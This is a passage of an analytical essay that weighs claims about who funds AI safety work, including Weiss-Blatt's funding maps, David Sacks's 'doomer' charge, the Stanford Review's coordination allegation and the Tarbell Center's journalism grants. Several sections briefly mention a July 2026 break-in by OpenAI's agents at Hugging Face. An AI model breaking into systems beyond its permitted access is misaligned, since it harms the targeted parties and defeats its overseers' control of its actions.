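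Finally, the investigator infers a purpose, and people who look at the same field have inferred opposite ones. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies, and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, to hold the industry back. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) thinks the companies warn of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Other investigators believe the network exists to slow the companies down, and a tie between a donor and a company is consistent with all three accounts.

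Campos and Schiff avoided some of these problems by writing a history of the donors as well as describing who they were. A history can show that the field's approaches and culture changed a good deal over two decades, which is hard to see on a map where a friendship from 2015 looks the same as one from last month.

### Weiss-Blatt's $2.9 billion

The best-known maps are by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the communication researcher who accused effective altruists of a bait-and-switch. In the one she published in October 2026, she put funding for the field at $2.879 billion, of which about $2.034 billion, or 71 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving. She left out $868.4 million that overlapped with other entries or was too uncertain, which was sensible and lets others test her result.

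Her total combines past grants, capital that donors have transferred, recommendations and projected commitments. Only the past grants are money that donors have definitely awarded for particular work. An organisation can keep transferred capital invested for years. A recommendation still needs a donor to act on it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, recommends grants, but funders such as Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, make the payments. Projected commitments are forecasts. So $2.879 billion is a rough measure of the money donors have given, set aside or may soon promise, and it is well above what the field has spent.

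If Weiss-Blatt counted all of 2026, that year makes up about half of Coefficient Giving's share of her map. Coefficient Giving expects its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building to pass $1 billion in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone. It has also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

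The table shows how that share changes under other ways of counting. The last row gives the share if her total includes $1 billion for 2026.

| Way of counting | Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $2.034 billion | $2.879 billion | 71% |
| Add the excluded money, none of it from Coefficient Giving | $2.034 billion | $3.747 billion | 54% |
| Add the excluded money, all of it from Coefficient Giving | $2.902 billion | $3.747 billion | 77% |
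| Leave out 2026 and the excluded money | $1.034 billion | $1.879 billion | 55% |

The 54 per cent is the lowest that Coefficient Giving's share could be once the excluded money is added. The share would be higher if some of that money came from Coefficient Giving or duplicated grants already on the map. Coefficient Giving still supplies more than half in every row, so Weiss-Blatt's main finding, that one donor dominates, is fairly robust. The share would fall to about 38 per cent only if 2026 were left out and all the excluded money were counted as coming from other donors.

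Such concentration makes it plausible that the donor influences what grantees do, because a group that loses its support has few other funders to turn to. It also supports the claim about growth. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked Alexander Berger whether organisations such as Redwood Research, which helped to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, would exist without philanthropy. Berger answered that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist" without it. He has an interest in saying so, but Redwood received $36 million in November 2025 from Coefficient Giving, whose grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years. It's hard to think of another funder that would have given as much.

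### How much of the growth is real?

Weiss-Blatt estimated in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* (Techdirt, December 2023) that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into the field since 2014. Her 2026 total is nearly six times as large, partly because of new funding and partly because it includes earlier funding that the first estimate left out.

For the earlier estimate, she used funders' websites and two public collections of donation data. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. She left out grants for nearer-term problems such as fairness, privacy and jobs. The data also lacked $665 million that had gone to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that including this money would raise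 the estimate from half a billion dollars to closer to $1.1 billion. Her total has since grown to about two and a half times that higher figure.

The missing money came from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it in 2021. Without it, Weiss-Blatt got both the field's total and the institute's main donor wrong. She wrote in Techdirt that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of the institute's funds. Counting Buterin's gift also makes Open Philanthropy look less dominant. Campos and Schiff put its giving at $330 million by 2023, which is about two-thirds of half a billion dollars but only 28 per cent of the larger sum.

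If the 2026 map does include the institute's $665 million, that change of scope accounts for slightly more than a quarter of the $2.379 billion difference between her two totals. Coefficient Giving says its commitments for 2024 to 2026 will total at least $1.519 billion, which would account for almost two-thirds. That leaves about $200 million for all other donors and changes in method. Her entries may not match these sums exactly, but the sums suggest that the field's funding really has grown fast, mostly because one donor sharply increased its giving.

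### Sacks and the billion-dollar plot

In November 2025, between those two estimates, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, the Fortune reporter Eva Roytburg (2025) summarised his charge as a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

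Sacks called this "propaganda money", but the billion that Weiss-Blatt counted covered efforts to study or reduce existential risk. Campos and Schiff found that more of such money had gone to technical problems than to social ones. A grant for research on how neural networks work is not advertising, even if the researcher later gives an alarming interview. Sacks would have had to sort the grants by purpose to find out how much the donors had spent on persuasion. Bankman-Fried's money is a particularly poor explanation for distrust in 2025, because his fund had collapsed three years earlier.

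As evidence that the money worked, Sacks cited polling in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Differences in the two countries' economies, their press and how freely people can criticise a technology that the government promotes could each explain part of the gap. Comparing American opinion before and after the large grants for public campaigns would be more useful, especially if the comparison separated people who had seen the campaigns from people who hadn't.

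Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the supposed propaganda has mostly failed. He added that a risk is no less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. That is true, but it doesn't answer Sacks's charge about where the public's fears came from.

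Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. Semafor reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that critical coverage, especially Politico's, had bothered the organisation, and that it brought in experienced political communications staff around the time it changed its name.

An investigator could easily draw a similar map around Sacks, a venture capitalist who wanted little regulation of AI while he advised the president on it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 he had left the White House and started an AI super PAC. Those ties are closer than most on Weiss-Blatt's maps. They are a good reason to check his claims, but they don't make them false.

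### The "AI safety blob"

The Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, tracks people's careers more than grants. Its report *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (21 September 2026) argues that people who once tried to control speech on social media are now moving into AI, where they could decide what AI systems say and who may use them. It describes a cycle in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming incidents, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power.

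Its most detailed example is Aviv Ovadya, a former fellow of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. In 2021 he sent Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning Donald Trump or restoring his account, such as delaying his posts for seven days. In 2023 OpenAI put him on a committee that advised on applications for ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Later that year he published an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, which belongs to the National Endowment for Democracy, an organisation the American government funds. The foundation concludes that the endowment and its circle are taking part in a shift from policing speech to governing AI.

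All of these facts could be true even if the endowment had no influence over AI policy. The conclusion requires influence to pass from the endowment to its journal, from the journal to one of its many contributors, from him to an OpenAI committee, and from that committee to laws on AI. If each of these four steps had a 70 per cent chance of happening, which is generous, the whole chain would work about one time in four. The last step looks especially doubtful, because the committee advised on experiments in public participation, while the laws under discussion in 2026 were about dangerous models.

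The foundation also discusses METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and calls it Anthropic's favoured evaluator. It notes that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders and that METR works with RAND, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration are not evidence about the quality of METR's tests. RAND's significance in these investigations depends heavily on which funder the investigator chooses to emphasise. Bordelon focused on its grants from Open Philanthropy, while the foundation focuses on its government money. Both kinds of funding are real, but neither is enough to identify who directs RAND's work.

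The foundation's stronger point about conflicts of interest is that investors in the AI laboratories also support the institutions that assess them. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested early in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond. When Smith raised the impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said it was "definitely not" and that he didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. His answer was about that rivalry, so it does little to address the concern about Moskovitz's investment.

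The investments don't show what the donors want. Rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors would probably raise the value of its shares, while a slowdown that applied to every company might lower it. The conflict of interest is a good reason to require evaluators to disclose who funds them and to let others repeat their tests, even without proof that anyone has acted in bad faith.

### Was the slowdown campaign premeditated?

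The most specific accusation appeared on 29 October 2026 in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. He argued that effective altruists had exploited three events of that summer: the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies; and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic.

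OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited it, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act. Wang points out that Anthropic ranks among the top contributors to both men. But companies may not donate to federal candidates, so such rankings count money from a company's employees and its political action committee. Lieu's office may well have had a draft ready, since two days is very little time to write a bill. In the 1980s the political scientist John Kingdon described how advocates of all kinds keep proposals ready for a crisis that will make people listen. Having a draft ready wouldn't show that Lieu was working with anyone else on Wang's list.

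The employees' statement followed on 28 July. Wang describes it as a call for the government to slow down AI development, but the text of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more cautious. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing the automation of AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also read it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown became necessary. The statement doesn't mention Hugging Face, which is odd if the organisers' aim was to exploit the break-in.

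It was organised with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and Wang traces their connections to effective altruism. Guidelight's Page Hedley has had an account on the movement's main forum since 2015 and spoke at one of its conferences in 2016. He was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, and he advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. His colleague Steven Adler gave to a political committee whose money comes mostly from a group that Anthropic funds. Encode's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

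These links make it very likely that the organisers knew people in the movement and shared some of its beliefs, but they are much weaker evidence of a plan. Hedley was at Longview from 2024 to 2025, starting more than a year after the FTX fund ended. A forum account from 2015 can't show what its owner was arranging in July 2026. A person who gives to the same committee as Anthropic may just want the same candidates to win.

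Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Duncan (2026) writes in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and that his resignation letter introduced many people to the idea that AI might end the world. Duncan is critical of the movement, and his essay is about its history of abuse and extreme ideas. Campaigners naturally used the letter, but they could have done so without the advance knowledge that "premeditated" implies.

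There is also a simpler explanation for why so many people called for a slowdown at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described industry leaders coming to agree that they might soon need to slow down, although no company could risk doing so alone. Sam Altman said that week that he had discussed the need to slow down. A company that cannot slow down alone has its own reason to want the government involved, and employees at these companies had just seen a summer of startling advances.

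The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Those who left comments gave various reasons for signing. Dawn Song cited her own tests of how well AI agents exploit software flaws, while Laura Weidinger wanted assurance that the technology would serve the public interest. Public comments may leave out private motives, so comparing the signatories with colleagues at the same companies who did not sign would be more informative. If the signatories were far more likely than these colleagues to have been through a programme that Coefficient Giving paid for, field-building probably contributed to the statement, whether or not anyone planned it.

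### What would prove coordination

Organisations share funding when the same donor pays them, and share beliefs when each would take the same position without the other. They coordinate when they agree on who will do what, and when. Any of these can occur without the rest. The professors who took FTX money without looking into its purpose shared a donor with MIRI's admirers but may not have shared any of their beliefs. National security hawks and effective altruists both favoured export controls, though many of the hawks had never received a grant from the movement's donors. Weiss-Blatt herself gives an example of coordination without shared belief: many people who signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development did not think AI was an existential risk, but wanted to draw attention to other dangers.

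Roytburg noted that Weiss-Blatt's map included hundreds of separate groups that used similar language but did not necessarily coordinate. Weiss-Blatt calls the network "top down" rather than grassroots, but a donor that creates an organisation may still let it choose its own message. The dates of the attacks on effective altruism could support an equally poor theory that its critics conspired. The Foundation for Freedom Online published its report on 21 September, Fortune described the administration's attacks two days later, and Weiss-Blatt's map and the Stanford Review's article followed in October. The critics share several claims and some targets, but they may simply have read one another.

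Proving coordination normally requires an internal document. In 1998 the New York Times obtained a plan that people from oil companies, think tanks and the American Petroleum Institute had drawn up to raise doubts about climate science. The purpose was written down, so nobody had to infer it from who had once worked for whom. The plan also named those involved, set out tactics and a budget, and defined victory partly as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in the science.

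An equivalent for the summer of 2026 would be a message from before 21 July that settled who would approach Lieu, who would collect signatures, and how they would use the next alarming incident. For Coxon, it would be correspondence from before 8 September arranging the timing of his resignation with campaigners. A grant agreement that made payment depend on calling for a slowdown would implicate the donor directly. Early drafts of *Pacing the Frontier* would help date the project but prove little by themselves, because every open letter needs someone to write it and ask people to sign.

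Donors work closely with their grantees, and Coefficient Giving is open about this. It writes that it considers it "part of our jobs to help create" organisations that it thinks should exist but don't. Its grantmakers have encouraged groups to come back with bigger plans, and it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Berger told Smith that regulators might later hire the experts philanthropy supports now. These statements are better evidence that Coefficient Giving intends to affect policy than any forum account or former job.

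## Who funds the researchers and reporters

The people who have investigated AI safety's donors have employers and donors too. Readers can ask who pays them, which side of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics they come from, and what they disclose. It matters even more whether anyone can check their claims independently.

A funding tie doesn't make a claim false, but it is a good reason to check the claim because it makes some mistakes, particularly omissions, more likely. In 2023 Bordelon reported in Politico on a licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott had emailed to people at the Omidyar Network, which also funds critics of AI safety. If one of them gave Politico the email, that person may have wanted to embarrass the AI safety camp. But RAND's spokesman confirmed the contents, so readers don't need to trust whoever supplied it. The motive would only help to explain why Politico received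 this email and not one that embarrassed the Omidyar Network.

### The critics in First Monday

When Hendrix interviewed the editors of the special issue, both had posts at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. Jacob Metcalf directed its programme on AI, and Jenna Burrell was an affiliate. Microsoft paid for the institute's founding in 2013 and made its last grant in 2017, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023). These dates agree with the institute's *Funder list*, where Microsoft does not appear after 2017. Its founder, danah boyd, has worked at Microsoft Research since 2009.

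The institute names donors who give more than $10,000, but it lets some stay anonymous to the public, and its 2022 list includes one anonymous donor. The list gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether one of the 16 funders for 2024 supplied half the money. They also can't identify any donors who gave through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for other donors. Two of Horizon's funders also manage such accounts.

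Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors worked on their study at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The Siegel Family Endowment gives CITP money for its fellows programme, which supports postdoctoral researchers. Ahmed was a postdoctoral fellow there, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe. DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, gave CITP $600,000, and Princeton University's *Gift expands impact of Center for Information Technology Policy* (2018) announced another gift without naming the donor. Nothing in these announcements connects the money with the study. Siegel also funds Data & Society, so an investigator could link the study's lead author to the journal's guest editors, but the link would be as weak as most of those in the Stanford Review.

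Ahmed's earlier work is more informative. Her biography in a Princeton SPIA seminar notice, *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, lists a research post at the AI Now Institute, so she came to AI safety from the community her study left unexamined. A researcher from neither community might have been quicker to notice habits the two share.

Émile Torres moved in the other direction. Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement the TESCREAL article criticises, often working on AI safety, before turning to AI ethics. Former members tend to know a movement's literature well, but they may also hold grudges. Readers can check the article's quotations against the originals, whatever Torres's motives, but they have to rely more on Torres's judgement for claims about what people in the movement really want.

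Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, but he named no source. Open Philanthropy's grant for Horizon's first class came to about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including training and support for host organisations. At that rate, even if all 35 fellows in the first two classes had worked in Congress in the same year, they would have cost about $6.7 million. Horizon's income in 2024 was closer to Metcalf's figure, but many of its fellows work outside Congress. Unless other programmes spent several million dollars, he overstated the amount. He was right that the donors paid for fellows in Congress, as their own records show.

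### The foundations behind AI ethics

The AI Now Institute says it takes money from foundations but not from companies. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, lists Microsoft Research and DeepMind among AI Now's past funders. Both accounts can be true, because AI Now's statement covers only its current funding.

Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, have since committed $500 million to Humanity AI, a joint initiative for this side of the field, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for AI Now and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, and $3 million for a project led by Data & Society. Seven of the ten foundations had already funded Data & Society. An organisation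 that lost one of these funders could turn to another, though this would be harder if the foundations made their decisions together. In 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than twice Humanity AI's $500 million, so Metcalf's complaint that his side has less money still seems justified.

AI Now says its funding is generally not earmarked for specific projects and it doesn't let funders dictate its areas of research. But the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* describes a $2 million grant to AI Now as support for the institute's work on national security and AI. A subject is broader than a project, and AI Now may have wanted to expand this work anyway. Still, the description shows that funding can favour one part of the institute's research over another without affecting its conclusions.

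### Ahmed's claim about hidden links

When Ahmed presented an early version of her study at Princeton, someone asked whether the AI safety community had a culture of disclosure like the one for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found the "hard opposite". She and some colleagues had seen people on web forums advise one another to omit or play down links to effective altruism.

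She did not name a post, a forum or a date, so readers can't check the claim from the interview. The posts Gleiberman collected are about when to mention extinction, not about hiding a connection with the movement.

Ahmed's description could also cover very different advice. A student group that leaves "effective altruism" off a poster may just want more people to come, whereas a researcher who conceals a grant hides a possible conflict of interest from readers. Links to the posts would show which kind she had seen. The large donors have hidden less than readers might infer from her answer, since much of the criticism of Open Philanthropy relies on grants that it published itself.

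### Who pays for the Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays reporters to cover AI at established news organisations. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom. Hosts have included CBS News, MIT Technology Review and TIME. Tarbell also publishes Transformer.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, lists nearly $26 million for Tarbell since 2022.

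| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven small donors | $39,193 | under 1% |

These figures help check Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder and adds that Tarbell has "a range of other funders". Tarbell has ten others, but together they supplied only 11 per cent of the money, and one of them gave $50. The statement is accurate, but it makes Tarbell sound less dependent on one donor than it is. Manifund isn't neutral, because it handled several of the small donations, but it links the grants to public sources that readers can check.

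Transformer's editors say its funders do not choose or review its stories, and they promise to disclose the relationship when they report on a funder or interview someone who works for one. They don't make clear whether the promise covers people who gave to Tarbell and not directly to Transformer. Marius Hobbhahn, whom Transformer interviewed about AI safety research outside universities, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell. He wrote that its journalists had read the papers, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most reporters he dealt with. He runs an organisation they write about, so he can judge their work well but also has an interest in good relations with them.

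Transformer's editors also say openly that they think there is a real chance AI will radically change society within decades and create serious risks, and that they choose what to cover with this in mind. Even so, Transformer has criticised AI safety researchers for their insularity. This is some evidence of independence, though a donor may welcome advice on how to improve a field it funds.

### The NBC story

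In late 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had threatened legal action against nonprofits that criticised it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors. According to Semafor, OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, but not about the reporting. OpenAI had a strong reason to point out any errors, so the fact that it did not is good evidence that the story was accurate.

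NBC added a note about the connection after the complaint. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends that a story identify any donor it mentions. The Future of Life Institute was an indirect donor, since it funded Tarbell, which paid the reporter. The Senate's forms for outside fellows also leave out indirect donors. In both cases, readers need to know about the indirect donor for the same reason they need to know about the direct one.

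Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, told Semafor that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles". People at Bloomberg, NBC and the Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows. Naina Bajekal, a spokeswoman for Coefficient Giving, said the organization is not involved in coverage decisions. She used to be the executive editor of TIME, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows.

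Semafor had ties of its own. It disclosed that it had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and had ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. In 2022 it had taken about $10 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, and after FTX collapsed it planned to buy out his stake. A specialist in the ethics of nonprofit news declined to give Semafor an opinion on Tarbell because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

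Public television has tried a stricter approach. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes PBS guidance that programmes should avoid "even the public perception" that funders have influenced professional judgements. The New York station WNET returned an Arnold Foundation gift less than three months after the series funded by the gift began, saying it wanted to remove any perception that the foundation's interests had affected the reporting. Under this standard, a newsroom would have to consider how a Tarbell fellowship looks to its audience, even if its editors have complete control.

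### The $10 million programme

In October 2026, Semafor's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that Tarbell would begin paying newsrooms directly. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) gave the total as at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first grants went to NPR projects. Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* lists $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk covering how AI intersects with politics, money and power.

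*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in grants over the four years before the pledge. Those grants were for $20,000 or less, whereas most of the new ones will be between $50,000 and $500,000. The site that published the article discloses that an AI system drafted it and editors revised it.

Crosson told Semafor that one firewall separates donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell discloses donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered with editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer.

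These rules protect journalists from interference in their stories, but Tarbell still decides which projects to fund. Its priorities include the leading AI companies and the influence they and their political allies have on American politics. NPR might have covered these subjects as much without the money. If not, the grants changed what its audience heard about, even though nobody at Tarbell edited the stories. A large Tarbell grant to investigate Coefficient Giving would be better evidence of independence than a firewall.

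Other donors also pay for coverage of AI. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists report on AI, and AI Now has a journalist-in-residence, Brian Merchant. At least seven donors listed by The Markup, a technology newsroom, have also funded Data & Society. Proof News, another newsroom, shares three donors with Data & Society. Someone who wanted to accuse the AI ethics community of buying coverage could point to much the same kind of funding ties as Tarbell's critics do.

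OpenAI funds journalism programmes too. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, reported that the company was giving the Lenfest Institute $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for its products. The institute owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, which reported that Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested early in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. OpenAI's funding of the newspaper's owner is a reason to look for other records of those investments.

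### The Washington Examiner's investigations

The Washington Examiner investigated Tarbell twice. In late 2025, its *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reported that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics in the 2025 fellows' articles. The Examiner gave no counts. It also did not compare the fellows with other reporters who covered AI, so it could not show that the fellowship had affected the fellows' choice of stories.

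The Examiner's examples also fit the accusation poorly. They included eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, mostly the kind of present harms that critics accuse AI safety's donors of neglecting. The Examiner acknowledged that fellows had written some positive stories. It also acknowledged that negative headlines attract more readers, which gave editors a reason to want negative stories regardless of who paid the reporter.

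The Examiner's account of the funding is more accurate. It named Open Philanthropy as Tarbell's largest donor and put the Future of Life Institute's contribution between $100,000 and $1 million, and Manifund's record matches both claims. But the Examiner also described the Future of Life Institute as funded by Open Philanthropy without mentioning Vitalik Buterin, who gave the institute far more.

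The second investigation, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), appeared on 17 September 2026 and reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. Tarbell has such backers if early investors count as allies. Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together supplied 97 per cent of the money in Manifund's record.

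This does not show that Tarbell's journalism helps Anthropic. Semafor found that the fellows had produced stories critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone could test for bias by comparing how often the fellows and other reporters in the same newsrooms criticise each company. If the fellows were much gentler with Anthropic, the headline's quotation marks around "independent" would be easier to justify.

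### Owners and advocacy groups

The owners of the Examiner and Politico also have their own interests. Philip Anschutz, a billionaire who supports conservative causes, launched the Examiner in 2005, so its suspicion of donors who mostly support Democrats is not surprising. Axel Springer, the German publisher that bought Politico in 2021, agreed in December 2023 to let OpenAI use its journalism. Bordelon had just published his critical report on the Senate fellows that OpenAI was helping to fund, although a reader might expect the deal to make Politico go easy on OpenAI.

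Figures from advocacy groups can be harder to trace. The New York Post reported an estimate by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that donors centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion. On the blog Pixel Envy, *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the Post's story deceptive. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a determined critic of the same donors, had counted less than half that amount for the field. The Bull Moose figure therefore probably includes large sums that Coefficient Giving spent on work unrelated to AI, such as preventing malaria.

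The Post also quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future. Obsolete reported that OpenAI denied funding either organisation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund Leading the Future with his own money, so the company's denial could still be true. A search for payments from OpenAI alone would miss his contribution.
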